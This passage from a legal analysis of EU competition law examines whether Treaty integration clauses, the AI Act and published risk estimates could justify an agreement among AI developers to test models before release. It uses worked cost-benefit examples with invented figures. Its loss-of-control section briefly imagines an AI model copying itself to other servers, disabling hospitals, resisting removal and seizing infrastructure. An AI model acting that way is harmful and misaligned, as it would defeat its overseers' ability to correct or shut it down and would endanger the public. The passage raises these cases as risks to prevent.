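The integration clauses could cover AI safety without mentioning it, because they list what the EU protects rather than what might endanger it. Article 11 doesn't mention washing machines, but the Commission took their pollution into account in *CECED*. The developers need a clause that protects whatever the catastrophe would damage, in words strong enough to affect how a judge interprets the exemption.

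The table compares the candidate provisions in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Charter.

| Provision | What it protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 TFEU | The environment | Requirements "must be integrated" into EU policies and activities |
| Article 168(1) TFEU | Human health | A high level of protection "shall be ensured" in all EU policies and activities |
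| Article 9 TFEU | Human health, employment and other social aims | The EU "shall take into account" related requirements |
| Article 12 TFEU | Consumers | Requirements "shall be taken into account" |
| Article 7 TFEU | All the EU's objectives | The EU "shall ensure consistency" between its policies |
| Article 3 TEU | Peace, well-being, sustainable development and other aims | No specific duty to integrate them into other policies |
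| Charter, Articles 2 and 6 | Life, and liberty and security | Respect for individual rights |

"Must be integrated" is stronger than "shall take into account". An authority takes health into account if it considers the argument and gives a sensible reason for rejecting it. To integrate a requirement, the authority must make it part of the policy, so it would need to explain how its idea of progress reflects that requirement. Jans notes the same contrast within the Treaty's environmental provisions, some of which list matters that the EU need only take into account.

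The history of Article 11 also suggests that the verbs matter. In 1987 environmental requirements became "a component" of other policies. In 1993 the drafters changed the wording to "must be integrated", which Jans calls much more forceful. In 1997 they moved the clause to the Treaty's opening principles.

Two clauses concern health. Article 9 uses the weaker verb, but Article 168(1), in the Treaty's title on public health, requires that a high level of health protection "shall be ensured". This may be even stronger than Article 11, because it specifies a result. Its history is similar to Article 11's. The 1993 version made health requirements "a constituent part" of other policies, and the Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, introduced the present wording, which Article 35 of the Charter repeats. If Article 11 can influence the meaning of "progress", Article 168(1) probably can too.

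Articles 9, 11, 12 and 168(1) TFEU do not exempt competition policy. They contain no list of the policies they apply to, unlike Article 13 on animal welfare, whose list omits competition.

The other candidates are weaker:

- **Consumer protection.** Article 169(1) TFEU says that consumer protection includes consumers' health and safety, which sounds promising. But EU consumer law usually protects individuals who buy for private purposes, so it would leave out a hospital that uses an AI model and a member of the public who doesn't. Article 169(1) also protects consumers' economic interests, which a delay or a higher price would harm. The title of Casarosa's *The Inactive Integration Clause* (2022) is a fair indication of Article 12's reputation.
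- **Consistency.** The Institute of Alcohol Studies, a British research body, reads Article 7 to mean that health is not subordinate to competition law and that the two policies should be consistent. That is a reasonable interpretation, but Article 7 doesn't tell a judge what to do when two objectives conflict. It also requires the EU to stay within the powers that the Member States have given it.
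- **The aims in Article 3 TEU.** These include the well-being of the EU's peoples and solidarity between generations, which would suit an agreement meant to protect people not yet born. They also include "scientific and technological advance", which an opponent of an agreed delay would certainly quote.

The Charter rights that seem relevant to catastrophic risk mostly concern the duties of public authorities. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), on the retention of phone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that the right to security does not oblige authorities to take specific measures against particular crimes. The right to life goes further. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must regulate dangerous activities to protect life. The Charter's right to life has the same meaning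 as the right applied in that case, so it may support a duty to regulate AI. Such a duty would not necessarily require an authority to approve an agreement between companies, but a judge could cite the right as a reason to consider the lives at stake.

Jans worries about the number of integration clauses. The environmental clause was originally the only one, but since the Lisbon Treaty "everything has to be taken into account with everything". He thinks this weakens each clause and makes the Court more likely to defer to the EU's political institutions. The additional clauses help developers by putting health in the same position as the environment. But a judge who has to consider so many objectives has less reason to give any one of them special weight.

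### A clause on culture in a competition case

The General Court's 2013 judgment in *STIM* is the best example of a court applying one of the non-environmental clauses to Article 101(3). Stim is a Swedish society that licenses music for composers and songwriters. It and similar societies abroad had authorised one another to license their catalogues, so a broadcaster could get a licence for all of their music from its national society, but only for that society's country. In 2008 the Commission found that 24 societies had breached the competition rules by coordinating these territorial limits for internet, satellite and cable use.

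Stim relied on the culture clause, now Article 167(4) TFEU, under which the EU "shall take cultural aspects into account". It argued that the system ensured that every licence included less popular music, and that cultural diversity was important enough for the four conditions to be met. The General Court accepted part of this argument. It held that the Commission had to consider cultural diversity when it applied Article 101, and agreed that the societies' cooperation benefited diversity because some broadcasters would otherwise pay only for the most profitable music.

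The General Court still ruled against Stim. In paragraph 103 it held that the clause "implies only" that one must bear cultural diversity in mind when considering the four conditions, particularly indispensability. The clause did not shift the burden of proof from the companies to the Commission. The territorial limits were not indispensable because the societies could have kept the shared licences without coordinating those limits.

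AI developers can take from *STIM* that a clause with the weaker wording is relevant to all four conditions, including the first. The health clause in Article 168(1) is worded more strongly, so it should be at least as relevant. But the word "only" is hard to reconcile with a separate ground of exemption. The General Court also never had to decide whether cultural diversity alone could meet the first condition, because the Commission had already accepted that the shared licences improved the distribution of music, a conventional gain.

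In the related cases, several other societies disputed the Commission's evidence that they had coordinated the limits at all, and they won partial annulments, which the Hellenic Copyright Organization lists beside Stim's defeat. Stim relied on culture alone in its written case and disputed the evidence only at the hearing, which the General Court ruled was too late. Developers who invoke an integration clause should therefore not neglect the ordinary defences.

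### An agreement to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic

Article 168 is well suited to an agreement among the leading developers not to release a model until outside testers confirm that it gives no substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The article requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies. It also directs the EU's own health action towards removing "sources of danger" to health and combating serious cross-border threats, such as pandemics.

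The developers would then have to connect health to the wording of the exemption. A reliable test for dangerous biological capabilities is clearly a technical achievement, but the parties would dispute whether its value lies only in what customers would pay for or also in the lives it protects. Article 168(1) supports the broader view. An authority that treated a model's potential to cause a pandemic as irrelevant to progress could hardly claim to be ensuring a high level of health protection in competition policy.

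Health policy belongs mainly to the Member States, since Article 6 TFEU generally allows the EU only to support what they do. In *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), the Court confirmed that health requirements are part of the EU's other policies, but it annulled a general ban on tobacco advertising because the ban went beyond the internal market power the EU had relied on. Applying Article 101(3) is plainly within the EU's powers, so health may guide how authorities apply it. By the same logic, health can't extend the exemption beyond its four conditions.

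Because the evidence about pandemic risk will be uncertain, the developers might cite the precautionary principle. It allows authorities to act against a serious danger before science has fully established it, and Article 191(2) TFEU makes it a basis of environmental policy. Jans notes that the integration clause helped to justify applying it in other fields, and cites *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs. The Court of First Instance there described precaution as a general principle that protects public health, safety and the environment, and gives them precedence over economic interests. The reference to safety helps the developers, because safety has no integration clause of its own. But the same court held in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), on antibiotics in animal feed, that authorities need a scientific assessment and can't rely on a purely hypothetical risk.

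The precautionary principle also governs what public authorities may do under uncertainty, whereas Article 101(3) requires companies to prove their claims. After *STIM*, a court is unlikely to let precaution reverse that burden. Galli and Santoni think the principles in Article 191 are relevant when authorities set enforcement priorities or design remedies, but don't determine the outcome of individual cases. An authority might therefore cite precaution as a reason not to pursue a well-designed testing agreement, but a customer could still sue the developers for damages.

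The health clause can also count against an agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineered pandemic would kill 5 million people in the EU and that the agreement lowers its annual probability by 1 in 10,000, preventing 500 expected deaths a year. If testing delays some medical uses of AI and so causes 50 deaths a year, the health argument is still strong. But if the developers agreed to a general pause that caused 1,000 deaths a year, they could not rely on health.

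Developers might also rely on Article 11. Jans thinks that "environmental protection requirements" include the objectives in Article 191(1), one of which is protecting human health. But as an aim of environmental policy, this normally means preventing illness from, for example, polluted air or water. A pathogen designed with an AI model does not fit this meaning well. Since Article 168(1) is at least as strong, developers would gain little from the argument.

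### Loss of control

An integration clause is much harder to find for an agreement meant to prevent loss of control, where a developer can no longer correct or shut down its AI system. No clause protects human control over technology as such. The developers could cite the health clause for the risk that a system disables hospitals, and Article 11 for the risk that it destroys ecosystems. But no integration clause obviously covers a system that seizes financial or military infrastructure, or one that leaves people healthy but with no say over their own future.

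Under Article 196 TFEU, the EU encourages Member States to cooperate in preventing "man-made disasters", and Article 222 requires the EU and its members to act together when one occurs. Losing control of a powerful AI system could cause such a disaster. However, neither article is an integration clause, and civil protection is another field in which the EU only supports the Member States. National security remains each state's sole responsibility under Article 4(2) TEU. To rely on disaster prevention, the developers would have to combine it with the general duty of consistency in Article 7 TFEU and perhaps the aim of well-being in Article 3 TEU.

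This argument is possible but weak. Even for sustainability, Galli and Santoni prefer the specific environmental mandate to "diffuse references to general policy coherence", and developers worried about loss of control would have little to rely on except such references. Well-being is also such a broad aim that it would exclude almost nothing.

The developers would do better to describe a specific way loss of control could harm people. For example, a model might copy itself to other companies' servers and disable hospital networks while resisting removal. If the agreed tests could detect the ability to do this, the developers could rely on the health clause. However, this argument would leave out the permanent loss of human control, which may be the outcome they most want to prevent.

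### Whether the AI Act supplies the missing objective

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, deals with dangers that the Treaties don't name. Its purposes include a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights against the harmful effects of AI. It also defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach, or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its recitals mention weapons development and problems in keeping models aligned with human intentions.

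Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

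The AI Act can't make preventing loss of control an objective that counts under Article 101(3), because the Act is secondary law, meaning legislation that the EU institutions adopt under the Treaties, and secondary law can't change what a Treaty article means. Paragraph 42 of the 2004 Guidelines accordingly refers to the goals of other *Treaty* provisions. If a regulation could add an objective to Article 101(3), the European Parliament and the Council could rewrite the exemption by ordinary legislation and change it back a few years later.

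The AI Act is still good evidence of how existing Treaty objectives apply to AI. The legislature based it mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the power to harmonise national laws for the internal market. Article 114(3) requires the Commission's proposals on health, safety, environmental protection and consumer protection to start from a high level of protection. The Act therefore suggests that the EU legislature regards dangerous AI capabilities as a matter of health and safety. This would help a developer answer a judge who thought loss of control was too speculative to consider. The code is weaker evidence, because independent experts drafted it and companies choose whether to sign.

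The EU amended the Act in 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would mainly have postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, and left the core duties in Article 55 unchanged. A lawyer should check the amended text before relying on a particular duty or date.

### What an agreement adds to existing duties

Developers can claim credit only for what goes beyond the Act, so the value of an agreement depends partly on its date. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. A testing agreement that looked valuable in early 2025 may therefore add much less to what the Act requires now.

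Article 55 of the AI Act sets no common threshold for acceptable risk. Under the code of practice, each signatory defines its own criteria and promises not to proceed if a model fails them. A shared threshold would add protection if some developers had set theirs too low. It could also cover a company that refused to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could lose control of a model during that period, while using it internally. The code's signatories are expected to assess risks during development, but binding rules on how they may use unreleased models could go well beyond that. For loss of control, an agreement could probably add most by setting such rules.

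The existing duties do not protect an agreement from competition law either. Nowag explains that companies have a defence if the state forces them to behave in a certain way, but not if it encourages them or leaves them room to choose. The AI Act requires each provider to manage its own risks and encourages participation in codes of practice. It does not require rivals to agree on a threshold or a release date, so developers who made such an agreement would still need an exemption.

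Kingston reports that supporters of private environmental initiatives argue against leaving environmental goals to legislators because states may be too slow to solve the problems alone, and because the problems cross borders and often originate with multinational companies. The same is true of AI, but this argument doesn't help developers where the AI Act already applies. They should therefore compare their agreement with Article 55 and the code clause by clause to identify what the agreement adds.

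## A worked example: one testing agreement under three readings

Suppose four AI developers agree to go further than the AI Act requires. None of them will release a model above a set level of capability until it passes shared tests for biological misuse and loss of control. Assume that Article 101(1) catches the agreement, so the developers need an exemption. All the figures for the agreement are invented and aren't estimates of how dangerous AI is.

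### The costs and benefits

EU customers spend €20 billion a year on the four developers' models. Before the developers pass on any savings, the agreement raises prices by 2%, which costs those customers €400 million a year. For simplicity, this sum stands for all the harm they suffer, including the wait for models that fail a test.

The developers claim these yearly benefits:

- **Fewer harmful failures.** Customers avoid 3,000 incidents, such as leaked records, that would have cost them €50,000 each on average.
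- **Pooled testing.** Separate tests would cost the developers €160 million, and shared ones cost €60 million. They test as thoroughly as before, so the saving doesn't come from weaker competition on safety.
- **Lower catastrophic risk.** The annual probability of a catastrophe that would cost people in the EU €5 trillion falls from 0.10% to 0.08%. The expected loss therefore falls from €5 billion to €4 billion.

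That last €1 billion is an average over many possible years, not a sum that anyone will find in a set of accounts.

| Yearly benefit | Calculation | Narrow reading (€ million) | Market-linked reading (€ million) | Broad reading (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful failures | 3,000 × €50,000 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Pooled testing | €160 million − €60 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lower catastrophic risk | €5 trillion × 0.02% = €1 billion | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
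| **Total** | | **250** | **550** | **1,250** |

The €300 million in the market-linked column is based on the assumption that 30% of the avoided loss would have fallen on the relevant market. The €1 billion in the broad column is based on the assumption that avoiding any of the loss serves a Treaty objective. That is easier to show for biological misuse than for loss of control.

The agreement meets the first condition on every reading, because its €250 million of ordinary gains is enough to count as an efficiency gain. The reading determines how much benefit the developers can count under the second condition, which requires that customers receive a fair share. Comparing the total benefits with the €400 million price rise is part of that second condition, and we do it here only to show how much the choice of reading matters. The benefits are €150 million less than the price rise on the narrow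 reading and exceed it on the other two.

The 30% is generous, because it puts €1.5 trillion of the loss on the relevant market, 75 times what EU customers spend on these models in a year. Customers can lose far more than they spend if a government takes the models offline, but an opponent would probably attack the 30% first. At 15%, the market-linked total only just equals the price rise, and at 5% it is €300 million. However, on the more generous interpretation of the Advocate General's Opinion in *RRC Sports*, a tangible effect on the market would let the developers count the full €1 billion.

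### When the choice of reading matters

If the tests work less well and the annual probability falls only from 0.10% to 0.098%, the reduction is a tenth as large and worth €100 million a year. The table shows the totals for both cases and for two reductions in between.

| Fall in annual probability (percentage points) | Value of the fall (€ million) | Narrow total (€ million) | Market-linked total (€ million) | Broad total (€ million) |
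|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 250 | 550 | 1,250 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 250 | 400 | 750 |
| 0.003 | 150 | 250 | 295 | 400 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 250 | 280 | 350 |

With the smallest reduction, every total is below €400 million, so the benefits don't cover the price rise on any reading of "progress". In this example, the reading affects the outcome only if the claimed reduction is at least 0.003 percentage points. Between 0.003 and 0.01 points, the benefits cover the price rise only on the broad reading. Above 0.01 points, they also cover it on the market-linked reading.

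The second condition would be stricter than these comparisons suggest, because it counts only benefits that reach the customers. With the larger reduction, customers would need to receive €150 million of the €1 billion benefit, or 15%, if the developers passed on the €100 million saved on testing. They would need €250 million if the developers kept those savings as profit.

Even on the narrow reading, customers' concern for others may close the gap. The European Commission accepts that customers may value a product more because it does less harm to others, and treats this as a form of quality. The missing €150 million is 0.75% of what customers spend, so if a good survey showed that they would pay 0.75% more to protect the public, they would break even, which is enough. The survey would have to separate this motive from the customers' interest in avoiding failures, or it would count the same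 €150 million twice. The Commission also warns companies not to project their own preferences onto consumers, and people who work on AI safety are at real risk of doing so.

### How published estimates state the probability

Real developers would have to define the event and the period, then estimate the event's probability with and without the agreement, rather than simply choosing 0.10% and 0.08%.

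The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes close to this form. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3% at baseline, 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

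That fall of 0.85 points is more than 40 times the one in the example. But the safeguards included a law requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders, and measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, so the developers couldn't claim the whole fall. The event is also far smaller than a €5 trillion catastrophe.

The experts' forecasts of AI progress were also poor. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. An authority should therefore check when a panel made its estimate and which models it had in mind.

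Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how to turn test results into a monetary estimate of harm. Righetti multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the likely deaths. If AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti puts the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

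The 90% range around the 1.0% runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of almost 90, whereas in the example a reduction that succeeds only on the broad reading and one that also succeeds on the market-linked reading differ by a factor of about three. The range around the lower figure overlaps with the range around the 1.0%, but some of the uncertainty affects both figures, so the overlap doesn't mean that the difference between them could just as well be zero. For instance, nobody knows how many people want to cause an epidemic, and a safety test wouldn't change that number. Developers should therefore ask their experts for a range for the *reduction* itself, as well as for the two probabilities.

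Broader surveys are less useful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected estimates from 272 experts. On average, they put the probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% under current practices and 12% with "pragmatic" measures. If the risk were constant, these figures would correspond to about 4.7% and 2.5% a year, so a developer who presented the five-year figures as annual would overstate the annual risk more than fourfold.

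Their definition of a catastrophe is also much wider, since a financial loss of $100 billion is enough. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They deliberately described the measures only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. They also describe the results as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. A court could reasonably take the survey as evidence that the risk is serious, but the survey can't show what one agreement between four companies would achieve.

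*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to produce something close to what these developers need by turning the companies' different definitions of dangerous capability into common minimum thresholds, measured in expected harm. For biological misuse, it concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model supplies knowledge, and there are no agreed ways to test how much AI helps with the later, physical steps of an attack.

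AI that automates AI research could make loss of control more likely, but Anterola and colleagues didn't model its expected harm. They proposed a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead. The part of the 0.02 points that comes from preventing loss of control would therefore be the hardest to defend.

These estimates are good enough to show that the risk isn't negligible, but not to distinguish a reduction of 0.02 points from one of 0.002, a difference that decides the outcome in the example. *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests a somewhat better method, in which one group writes detailed disaster scenarios, including ones that analysts haven't thought of before, and a separate group estimates their likelihood and cost as an insurer would. If neither group worked for the developers, an authority would have more reason to trust the result.

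An authority might also ask why the developers produce such a number only when they need an exemption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified probability multiplied by a quantified severity. Developers would be more credible if they used such figures in their own release decisions.

### Two drafts of the same claim

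A bad draft of the benefit claim might read:

> The agreement prevents an AI catastrophe, which could kill millions of people and cost trillions of euros. No price rise could outweigh a benefit of this size. The parties take safety seriously, and without common rules less careful companies would undercut them.

A better draft uses the same facts:

We compare the agreement with a situation in which each party obeys the AI Act and keeps its present tests. Under the agreement, the parties spend €100 million a year less on testing because they build one set of tests instead of four (Annex 1), and customers lose €150 million a year less to harmful failures (Annex 2). An independent panel estimates that the annual probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe costing people in the EU €5 trillion falls from 0.10% to 0.08%, with a range for the fall of 0.002 to 0.03 percentage points. This reduction is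 worth €1 billion a year on the central estimate, with a range of €100 million to €1.5 billion. About 30% of the avoided loss would have fallen on businesses that depend on the parties' models, and the rest on other people in the EU, whose health Article 168(1) TFEU protects. The benefit begins when a party first repairs or withholds a model because of the tests. In a trial, three of the parties' ten current models failed the tests, and the success rate of outside testers' attempts to obtain dangerous biological instructions fell from 24% before repairs to 3% afterwards (Annex 3).

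The bad draft promises certainty that nobody can deliver. It also counts the full cost of the catastrophe, €5 trillion in the example, instead of the €1 billion value of making it less likely. This overstates the benefit by a factor of 5,000, and a judge who notices may not trust the rest of the draft.

It doesn't explain what would happen without the agreement either. The sentence about careless companies addresses this, but with the argument about fair conditions of competition that the Commission rejects in its 2004 Guidelines. Evidence of what developers do without a common rule would be more persuasive. Anterola and colleagues describe such a case from April 2026, although it concerned cyberattacks. OpenAI classified a model as high-risk under its own policy and added safeguards. An Anthropic model did better on the same simulated attack, completing it in six of ten attempts against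 two of ten for OpenAI's model, but it triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. A shared threshold would have covered both models.

The better draft puts the ordinary gains first and keeps the sums separate, so a judge who rejects the €1 billion can still count the €250 million. It also identifies who benefits, as the European Commission requires for collective benefits. The developers would still have to prove the 30% and show that the businesses behind that figure are largely the ones paying the higher prices.

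The four developers should also state how much of the market they cover, since customers could switch to a fifth developer that sells untested models of similar capability.

The developers should include the range from the better draft, even though their lawyers may be uncomfortable that the agreement fails on every reading at the lower end. An authority will ask how uncertain the estimate is, and the developers are better off explaining why the panel chose 0.02 points than having an opponent reveal that the panel also considered 0.002.

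### Pooled research and an agreed delay

If the four developers shared only their research and tests, and each still decided when to release its models, the agreement would be much easier to justify. Suppose prices rose by 0.2%, costing customers €40 million, and the developers still saved €100 million on testing. Even on the narrow reading, the savings would be two and a half times the harm, and customers would break even if the developers passed on €40 million. The developers could also cite the lower risk of a catastrophe, but the outcome wouldn't depend on it.

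Suppose instead that the developers agree not to release any model above the set capability for six months, and the wait costs customers €600 million. The delay doesn't make testing cheaper, and customers who keep using the old models have as many failures as before. On the narrow reading, there is therefore no benefit to count, and the delay fails the first condition. If it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by 0.02 points for a year, the benefit would be €300 million on the market-linked reading and €1 billion on the broad one. Only the benefit on the broad reading would cover the cost, and if the reduction were ten times smaller, that benefit would also be too small.

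The 0.02 points would also be harder to prove. If the same models came out six months later with the same faults, the delay would only postpone the danger. The European Commission requires companies to discount future benefits, so a euro next year counts for less than a euro today. By the same logic, at a discount rate of 3% a year, postponing an expected loss of €1 billion by six months is worth only about €15 million.

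The developers could claim a lasting reduction in risk if they used the six months to test and repair their models. But they would have a better chance of an exemption if they dropped the fixed period and released each model as soon as it passed its tests.
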